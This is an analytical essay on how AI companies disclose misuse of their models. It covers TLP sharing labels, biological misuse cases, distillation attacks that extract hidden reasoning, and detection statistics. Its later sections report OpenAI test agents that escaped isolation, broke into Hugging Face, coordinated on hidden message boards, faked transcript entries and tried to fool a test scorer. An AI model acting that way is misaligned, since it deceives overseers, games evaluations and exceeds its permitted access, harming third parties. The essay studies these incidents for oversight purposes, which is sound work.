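Suppose that an AI company finds 50 internet addresses that a group of hackers is using and sends them to a security firm. If it labels them TLP:RED, the person who receives them can't share them with colleagues. If it labels them TLP:AMBER, the firm can give them to customers who need to block them, and the hackers may not find out. If it labels them TLP:GREEN, the firm can share them with its "community", which can include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country, according to the definitions reproduced in *Traffic Light Protocol*. The company should probably assume that the hackers will see anything it labels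 green.

The labels depend on trust because the protocol has no penalty for ignoring them, though a recipient who does so may lose access to future information. The labels limit who sees the information but not how recipients use it, so the Frontier Model Forum needed separate rules on use.

### The biological misuse cases

A chapter of Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons but could also have legitimate medical uses. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before, so it had little precedent for deciding what to leave out.

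Anthropic disclosed the general subject of each project, how the users got around its regional ban, roughly how much Claude helped, and whether its safeguards worked. Some of this was unflattering. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. In the two cases about toxins, Claude's biological safety classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not new compounds that might become medicines.

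Anthropic said it was withholding the names of the institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and research techniques, but it named a virus or a family of viruses in three of the five cases.

Anthropic's stated reason was fairness to the researchers, who are working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, and naming them or their laboratories could endanger them. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also reports that Anthropic withheld details partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz.

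This is a good reason to leave out names. It may also justify leaving out countries, because so few laboratories do some of this work that naming the country and the virus could identify the laboratory. But it does not explain why Anthropic withheld techniques. The obvious explanation is that the techniques could help someone make a weapon, and Anthropic could have said so in a sentence.

Anthropic told government authorities and the affected AI companies about the first case in May, four months before it published. The companies had a particular need to know, because the platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Only the competitor could stop that, and it would have needed account details that Anthropic could not reasonably have published.

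Two outside experts read the report before publication. One of them, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic had been careful not to claim that. Weber may have been drawing on his own knowledge of such programmes, or he may have claimed more than the evidence supported. Readers can't tell, because they don't know which institutions were involved.

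### Checking what a company says it shared

The main objection to limited disclosure is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic often says it shared intelligence "where appropriate", which could mean a full case file or a two-line email. Outsiders also can't check Klein's statement that Anthropic had privately shared the GTG-1002 indicators. After the September report, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

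The Frontier Model Forum is just as hard to check. It says its members have shared information successfully and that this has led to concrete improvements, but its updates don't give the number of warnings, how quickly members sent them or how many were useful. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement "unclear". A contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the forum would enforce it.

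Companies could publish how often they shared findings and with what types of recipient. Anthropic already publishes how many reports it makes about child sexual abuse material and how many requests it gets from law enforcement, so it could probably do the same for threat intelligence. But companies could inflate the total. For example, if one company reported 400 referrals, of which 390 were automatic notices containing a single internet address, and another reported 12 complete case files, the first would look far more helpful. A short note with each published case, such as "shared with one government and two AI companies in May", would be harder to inflate and would reveal little to the threat actor.

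Giving a reason for each redaction would be even easier for companies. Anthropic nearly did this in the dating app case, where it listed the types of indicator it had withheld and named Apple and Google as the recipients. But reasons are easy to copy and paste, and "to protect our safeguards" could cover almost anything. They are useful when readers can compare them with the missing detail, as they can with the biological cases.

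Publishing after a delay works when the danger fades. A company can name a vulnerable product once its maker has fixed it, or describe a fraud ring after the arrests. Delay doesn't help with techniques for making a pathogen more dangerous, which would be just as harmful in five years, or with the names of scientists who may have done nothing wrong. A company should say in advance what date or event will end the delay. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it still intends to publish.

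Confirmation from recipients is the best of these remedies because it doesn't rely on the company's word alone. A weak version already exists. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and worked with Verizon, the American telecoms company, to include some of the results in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Verizon evidently thought the results were worth publishing, but they were general findings about attackers, not a confidential warning that helped someone stop an attack.

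A stronger confirmation would state when the information arrived, whether the recipient already knew it and what the recipient did with it. Apple and Google, for example, could say whether Anthropic's details led them to remove any dating apps. But many governments would refuse to comment, and a company that wants more tips has a reason to overstate how useful earlier ones were. The Frontier Model Forum's praise for its own agreement is even weaker evidence, because its members both send and receive the information.

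An outside auditor could avoid some of these problems by reading a random sample of what a company shared and asking the recipients about it in confidence. AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). But auditors hired to monitor model safety may never look at referrals unless someone adds that to their job.

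## What published cases reveal about unpublished ones

The number of cases in a threat report is a poor measure of how much misuse there is or how hard the company works to stop it, though readers often use it as both. Even an auditor who read every referral a company made would learn only about misuse the company had found, and readers of threat reports see far less than that.

### How an operation becomes a published case

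A company has to detect an operation, investigate it and decide to publish it before the public hears about it. The number of published cases is therefore a product:

published cases = operations × share detected × share investigated × share published

Readers can't tell from the number of published cases alone whether misuse has changed, because that number also depends on how much the company detects, investigates and publishes. Suppose that threat actors run 1,000 operations on a company's model in a year. The company detects 20% of them (200), investigates half of those (100) and publishes 10% of what it investigates, which makes ten cases. If it doubles its detection rate to 40% and nothing else changes, it will publish twenty cases, although misuse has stayed the same. It would also publish twenty if misuse had doubled, or if it had decided to publish 20% of the cases it investigated.

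The shares also affect each other. If the company has only enough investigators for 100 operations a year, better detection will lengthen their queue, but the public will still see ten cases. Companies prefer to publish novel cases, so once a type of attack becomes common, a company may well describe fewer examples of it, and the published count could fall while the problem grows.

### The totals that companies do publish

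A count is more useful when readers know the total to compare it with. Anthropic (2025) publishes such a total on its Transparency Hub, a page of enforcement statistics. It banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. For July to December, it reported 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, and it reversed 1,700 bans, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for software developers.

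The number of bans more than doubled in six months, and outsiders can't tell why. Claude may have had more users, more of them may have misbehaved, or Anthropic may have caught more of them. The grounds for a ban may also have changed. The earlier page mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the later one added breaches of Anthropic's terms and of its policy on supported regions, which excludes countries such as China. If the later total includes people whom Anthropic banned only for being in an unsupported country, the two totals cover different kinds of bans.

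These totals are also too broad to judge a threat report by, because most of the banned accounts probably had nothing to do with spies or organised crime. A reader of ten published hacking cases needs to know how many hacking operations the company confirmed in total, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish that number.

The biology chapter of Anthropic's September report comes closest. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without this finding, readers of the chapter's five case studies could easily conclude that these institutions mainly use Claude for alarming work.

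A company can also go back and look for what it missed. Anthropic did this after it found that a setting had turned off the blocking and logging of harmful biological content in its contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

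This is much better evidence than an absence of published cases, because Anthropic searched everything. But it depends on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful content. Staff could test that roughly by reading a random sample of the chats the model did not flag. If they read 3,000 and found none harmful, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were harmful. In 133 million chats, there could still be up to 133,000 harmful ones.

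### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has made one serious attempt to describe more than its most striking cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had caught these accounts, and the team kept only those with enough detail to map onto the ATT&CK catalogue, so the 832 are not a random sample even of the accounts that Anthropic caught. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), calls them "just a subset" of all the accounts the company banned in that period and doesn't give the total.

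The team summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK. Together the accounts used all 14 of the catalogue's tactics and 482 of its techniques, and the median actor used 16 techniques. About two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered.

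The team also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 10, and someone who used Claude to write working malware but has no known victims gets 8 for threat profile, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 16 out of 30.

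Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice such people before there was a victim. This is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but as they acknowledge, it means the score measures how concerning an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to this rise, and a simple calculation shows how much.

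If Anthropic had become equally better at catching everyone, the share of riskier actors among those caught would not have changed, because it would also have caught proportionally more low-risk actors. Detection must have improved more for the riskier ones. Suppose 300 riskier actors and 600 low-risk actors use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 30% of each group, or 90 riskier and 180 low-risk actors, so a third of those caught are riskier. In the second half, it again catches 180 low-risk actors but catches 75% of the riskier ones, or 225. The share rises to 56% although the actors using Claude have not changed.

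Improved detection could therefore explain the whole increase only if Anthropic became two and a half times better at catching riskier actors and no better at catching the others. That would be a big change in six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

The techniques changed in the same direction. Account discovery (looking for valid accounts inside a network) became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. This adds only weak support, because it comes from the same selected accounts. The score also depends partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so updating them could change both an actor's rating and the chance of catching that actor.

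The study's first key finding begins with the claim that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may well be true, but the study can't show it because its cases were chosen for their detail.

A repeat of the study would be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. The repeat would probably find a larger share of these actors even if attackers had not changed. Anthropic could correct for this by also reporting their share among accounts that its March 2025 detectors would have caught.

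### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could, in principle, estimate how many operations a company misses.

Suppose a company finds 40 operations on its model. Outside researchers find 25, and 10 of these are also on the company's list, so the company caught 40% of the operations the researchers found. If it caught the same share of all operations, its 40 are 40% of the total, and the total is 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The two lists together contain 55 different operations, which leaves 45 that nobody found.

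The estimate of 100 depends on several assumptions, and AI misuse breaks all of them.

| Assumption | Why it fails for AI misuse | What happens to the estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The two searches are independent | Companies and researchers exchange tips | If the company found 5 of the 10 shared operations through outsiders' tips, it found 35 by itself, and the estimate should be 35 × 25 / 5 = 175 |
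| Someone can match the two lists correctly | Each company uses its own names and sees different traces | If there were really 12 shared operations and nobody recognised 2 of them, the estimate should be 40 × 25 / 12, or about 83 |
| Both searches cover the same operations | Outsiders often can't tell which model an attacker used | If only 15 of the outsiders' 25 used this company's model, the estimate should be 40 × 15 / 10 = 60 |
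| The set of operations stays the same | Operations start and stop, and people return after a ban under new names | The estimate can be wrong in either direction |
| Every operation is equally easy to find | Noisy operations attract everyone's attention | The estimate is too low |

The Russian hotel WiFi attacks, for example, are on both Microsoft's list and Anthropic's, but the two companies investigated them together, so the overlap is weak evidence of how likely either was to find the attacks alone. Matching cases across companies can also take a long time. OpenAI needed a detailed report from Anthropic to realise that the two companies had caught the same influence operator a year apart.

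Differences in visibility can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose there are really 250 operations, 30 noisy and 220 quiet. The company finds 18 of the noisy ones and 22 of the quiet ones, while outsiders find 15 noisy and 10 quiet. By chance, we would expect 9 noisy operations and 1 quiet one to be found by both. The company's total is again 40, the outsiders' total is 25 and the overlap is 10, so the formula again gives 100, which is 150 too few.

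Real lists can give equally misleading results. In September 2026, Anthropic named seven Chinese AI developers that it had caught distilling Claude. That month, a joint advisory from three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six that had done the same to American models. Five developers are on both lists. The formula gives 7 × 6 / 5, or about 8, which is the number of different developers on the two lists combined. That would mean nobody has escaped notice, which is hard to believe. The overlap may be large because the agencies probably relied partly on what American AI companies told them, and because large developers are the easiest to recognise.

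The 40% in the first example is more reliable than the 100, because it describes only the operations that outsiders found. A company could publish this figure without making most of these assumptions. Whenever researchers or journalists exposed an operation that had used its model, the company would only have to state whether it had already caught that operation. Over a few years, these statements would give the public a rough detection rate for the kind of misuse that outsiders can see.

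### Which threats security firms leave out

Companies miss some operations, and they also leave out some cases they know about. Research on the security industry, whose reports AI companies partly imitate, suggests that commercial interests affect which cases companies leave out.

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. The researchers expected the firms to neglect attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, because these victims can seldom afford protection. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed such attacks, and only 22 made them the main focus. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against specific targets.

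The 13% alone does not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks are on civil society. The study's evidence on APT28, a hacking group that the United States has linked to Russian military intelligence, is more convincing because it includes a benchmark. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns and 36% in another, but only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. In a report on a different group, the security firm Trend Micro listed a domain called "tibetnews" among its indicators without discussing what this implied about the victims.

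The study can't show why this happened, because Maschmeyer and colleagues say their data do not allow a causal analysis. They also say that independent researchers have their own bias, towards civil society. Security firms see most clearly what happens to their customers, so they may have missed many attacks on activists rather than chosen to leave them out. Deibert, one of the study's co-authors, directs Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware and produced some of the independent reports. He therefore has an interest in the study's conclusion, but the dataset is public, so sceptics can recount the reports.

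AI companies don't seem to neglect the same victims. Anthropic's September report covers systems for monitoring dissidents, and OpenAI's June report describes harassment of Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". But they may share the security firms' tendency to focus on China, Russia and Iran, which also feature heavily in AI companies' reports. The security firms attributed 88% of the attacks on civil society in their reports to those three governments, while the independent centres found more attacks by other governments than by those three.

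Politics and detection are both possible reasons for that. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese operator has to use a VPN or a reseller, which makes the account look suspicious before anyone has read a prompt. Someone doing the same work for a government in a supported country would not raise that suspicion.

### A motive is not a refutation

The research and advisory firm Forrester says in its post *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* that AI companies' threat reports are marketing, meant to show customers that the companies detected misuse, stopped it and added safeguards. Forrester also thinks that security teams who dismiss the reports for this reason lose valuable information, because only the companies that run the models can see this misuse.

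The companies give more public-spirited reasons. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns and help governments see new threats more clearly. These reasons can be both sincere and commercially useful.

A company's interests can also distort the public's picture even when every report is accurate. Suppose that a company confirms 100 findings that help its business or lobbying and 100 that do not. It publishes 50 of the helpful findings and 5 of the others, so about 91% of what the public reads suits the company. Readers could not discover this by checking the 55 published reports, because they would also need to know about the 145 findings that the company did not publish.

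A company's motive therefore justifies asking what is missing and checking whether its conclusions go further than its evidence, but it is little reason to think that the events did not happen.

### OpenAI's report on data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a finding that was very convenient for OpenAI, which depends on new data centres that face local opposition in the United States. In June, the company reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that had generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. It named this campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". A second group of accounts had criticised American tariffs and seemed to belong to a wider network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked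 Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry.

The evidence that the data centre campaign existed is fairly good. OpenAI published screenshots of the posts and described prompts in Simplified Chinese that asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. It also had a strategy report that the operators had uploaded, and judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and said that most posts got little or no engagement. If OpenAI were inventing a threat, it would probably have described a bigger one.

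The campaign is weaker evidence about opposition to data centres. OpenAI wrote that the operators were exploiting existing concerns in a legitimate debate, and that it found no evidence of meaningful breakout. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. But Bloomberg Government wrote in its headline that the accounts "fuel" the pushback, and someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that Chinese operators were behind much of it.

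OpenAI's account of this campaign would have been harder to misread if it had stated how many accounts OpenAI banned, how many posts they produced and how many of those were about data centres. The same accounts also insulted Chinese dissidents and tried to get a YouTuber to criticise American policy. If only 5% of their posts were about data centres, the operators were probably trying out a topic in the news, whereas 80% would probably mean they had instructions to work on it. The report's title and its name for the campaign both suggest that they had instructions, but the published evidence fits either explanation.

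OpenAI said it published the report to help industry, governments, civil society and the public identify foreign actors' attempts to manipulate legitimate debates. It also described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth, which is an argument for building them that the posts neither support nor undermine.

### Reports on rivals that copy models

OpenAI and Anthropic have an even more direct interest in their reports on distillation, because the threat actors are their competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also argued that such attacks strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already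 supported.

Anthropic gave some grounds for naming the three companies. It had matched internet addresses and payment methods, traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and found request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check any of this, but it explains how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

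OpenAI explained much less. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, linked people working for Moonshot to the core of an attack on the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text in another. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of users reached 15,000 by 28 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the post cited no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told Johnson that it would not share more "for security reasons".

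Other sources support parts of the story. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so the method is real. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot using almost the same method on Claude. Just Security, a law and policy site, treats an earlier OpenAI disclosure to Congress as corroboration of Anthropic's claims. The disclosure does add some support, because the two companies have separate logs. But they have the same rivals and share information through the Frontier Model Forum, so they are less independent than a victim or a disinterested researcher would be.

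The American agencies back the companies as well, although the US government also has a stake in competition with China. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique. The point about distillation is true, and Anthropic agrees with it, but it does not answer the charge that the developers used thousands of fake accounts.

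Taken together, this is fairly strong evidence that Chinese developers copied American models on a large scale. The evidence on how much they gained is weaker. In February, Anthropic wrote that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. This claim matters most for export controls, because if it is false, their progress may mean the controls are not working. Anthropic can tell from its logs what a rival collected, but not how much worse the rival's model would have been without it.

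In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out the company's defences and its view of the danger. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), describes an experiment published by OpenAI, which trained copies of the same small model on either a larger model's full reasoning or the summaries and answers that users normally see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. This shows that stolen reasoning is useful, but not how much of any particular Chinese model came from it. According to the same report, OpenAI has also called on Congress to strengthen export controls.

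Counts of distillation have the same problem as counts of cases. In February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In September, it attributed more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its copying, but in the meantime Anthropic had also strengthened its classifiers and discovered that DeepSeek was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, which the February report did not mention. OpenAI's ban counts are also hard to interpret. It has banned thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and the number rose sharply in the summer, when OpenAI was also trying harder to catch such accounts.

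One of OpenAI's November figures does have a clear denominator. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Because these are shares of attempted attacks, readers can see that the newer model resists them far better. The result covers only the attacks that OpenAI tried, and real attackers will look for others.

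### Statistics that would settle the matter

Companies could answer most of these questions without naming a threat actor or revealing how their detectors work.

| Question | Statistic that would help |
|---|---|
| Is misuse increasing? | The share of harmful conversations in a random sample of all traffic, judged by the same method each time |
| How much does the company miss? | The share of planted test operations that it finds, and of operations exposed by outsiders that it had already caught |
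| Are attackers becoming more dangerous? | Risk ratings for accounts that an unchanged set of detectors would have caught |
| Does the company investigate what it detects? | Operations flagged, investigated and confirmed in each half-year, by type of misuse |
| Do the published cases represent the rest? | Confirmed operations by type, apparent origin and impact, with published and unpublished ones side by side |

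A random sample would need to be very large to measure rare misuse such as weapons work, so it suits fraud and spam better. Planted tests can cover the rare kinds. If testers run 20 imitation operations without warning the investigators, and the investigators find 8, the detection rate is 40%, and this figure does not depend on tips or on matching names. However, real attackers may behave differently from testers.

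The last row of the table is the most useful for judging selection by interest. Suppose a company publishes ten influence operations and nine of them are Chinese. That gives readers a fair picture if 90 of the 100 operations it confirmed were also Chinese, but a misleading one if only 30 were, even if all ten reports are accurate. The company already has these numbers, and attackers would learn far less from a table of totals than from the case studies it already publishes.

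## Who checks the company's account

Even if a company published such a table, outsiders would still have to trust the company for every number. Most claims in threat reports get no outside check, and the checks that do happen vary widely in what they can establish.

| Kind of check | What it can establish | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the report contradicts itself | Everything else |
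| Journalists' questions | Missing reasons, unclear wording, some errors | The company's answers |
| Independent discovery of the same operation | That the operation happened, and how it looked from outside | What the AI did, and what the company knew |
| An investigator with access to records | Whether the account of one case fits the logs | That the company handed over the right logs |
| An audit of the whole reporting process | Whether the published cases fairly represent the rest | That the company recorded its cases in the first place |

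Anthropic explained why it blamed China for the GTG-1002 attacks when journalists asked, but it chose what to answer. Microsoft's overlapping report on the hotel WiFi attacks is stronger support, though the two companies had worked together on the case. No AI company appears to have had its whole threat reporting process audited.

### What the public learned about Hugging Face, and when

Outsiders checked OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in several of these ways, which makes the case a useful test. OpenAI was reporting on its own agents rather than on a customer, so its disclosures were closer to incident reports than threat reports. But OpenAI held most of the evidence, as AI companies do in threat reports, and it had more reason than usual to present it favourably.

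| Date in 2026 | Source | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into its systems, and it did not know whose model they used |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's, and they were trying to cheat on a hacking test |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure |
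| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in late May |
| 26 August | METR | About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 had joined the attack |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the most independent evidence in the case, because Hugging Face wrote it before anyone had told it that OpenAI was involved. The disclosure described a swarm of agents that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Investigators working from OpenAI's records later also found that the agents reached Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. The match between the two accounts is good evidence that the basic story is true.

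Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own servers, but not why they did it or what had happened at OpenAI beforehand. The public had to rely on OpenAI for that information.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account quickly, five days after Hugging Face's, although no law required it to tell the public. It disclosed some embarrassing facts, including that it had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. OpenAI called its findings preliminary. But it said that the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and did not mention that agents had been getting around that isolation for weeks.

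OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was much franker. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI also said that it had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests, and that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Outsiders could hardly have learned these facts if OpenAI had not volunteered them.

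Accounts still differ on whether OpenAI detected the attack itself or learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and then notified the company. California says in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have become aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The two accounts may describe different moments, since Hugging Face had already published its post when OpenAI's alert went off. The alert log and the first messages between the two companies would probably settle the question, but neither is public.

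### METR's investigation

OpenAI let outside researchers examine its records at the end of July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. It came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

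| Term | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
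| Not available | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

On 21 July, OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models behind the attack were fixated on finding solutions to the test. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents had already got the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their methods.

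In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

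The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts, and this test is their most useful work for judging other companies' reports. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set of transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

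OpenAI then ran a simple search for every agent that had accessed the main message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

From the fuller set, the investigators also learned that at least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These fakes were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better ones.

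If the investigators had accepted the first set they received from OpenAI, they would have published a report based on less than a third of the evidence. There is no sign that OpenAI chose that set to mislead anyone. A search for known signs of an attack will miss activity that nobody knows to look for.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. METR therefore could not say whether OpenAI should have acted on the warning signs in May, which is probably the most important question about the company's conduct. METR also did not see OpenAI's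 report before publication or check the report's claims.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text). The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis. This happened to make its findings more independent of OpenAI.

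OpenAI's right to redact is a serious limit, but METR handled it well by stating on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed no information that was important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. OpenAI also commented on the emphasis and tone of the drafts, and METR made some changes in response.

METR also disclosed that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. Wijk and colleagues say that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who refuses payment still depends on the company to be invited back.

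### California's lawsuit

A government can demand records that a company would prefer to keep private. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the incident and sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main allegations about disclosure.

The first allegation is that OpenAI misled the public before the attack with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The second is that it obstructed the state's investigation afterwards. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

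OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information and would continue to. His statement contradicts the claim of obstruction in general terms, but it doesn't explain what OpenAI handed over or withheld. No court has ruled on the allegations.

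Pusateri has a point about other companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment.

The figure of more than 80 losses of control shows what legal powers can add. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI had mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had accessed in other tests and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be true if most of the 80 cases were minor or came to light later. But the public can't tell, because it has neither a list of the cases nor a definition of "lost control". It also doesn't know how many tests OpenAI ran.

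### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

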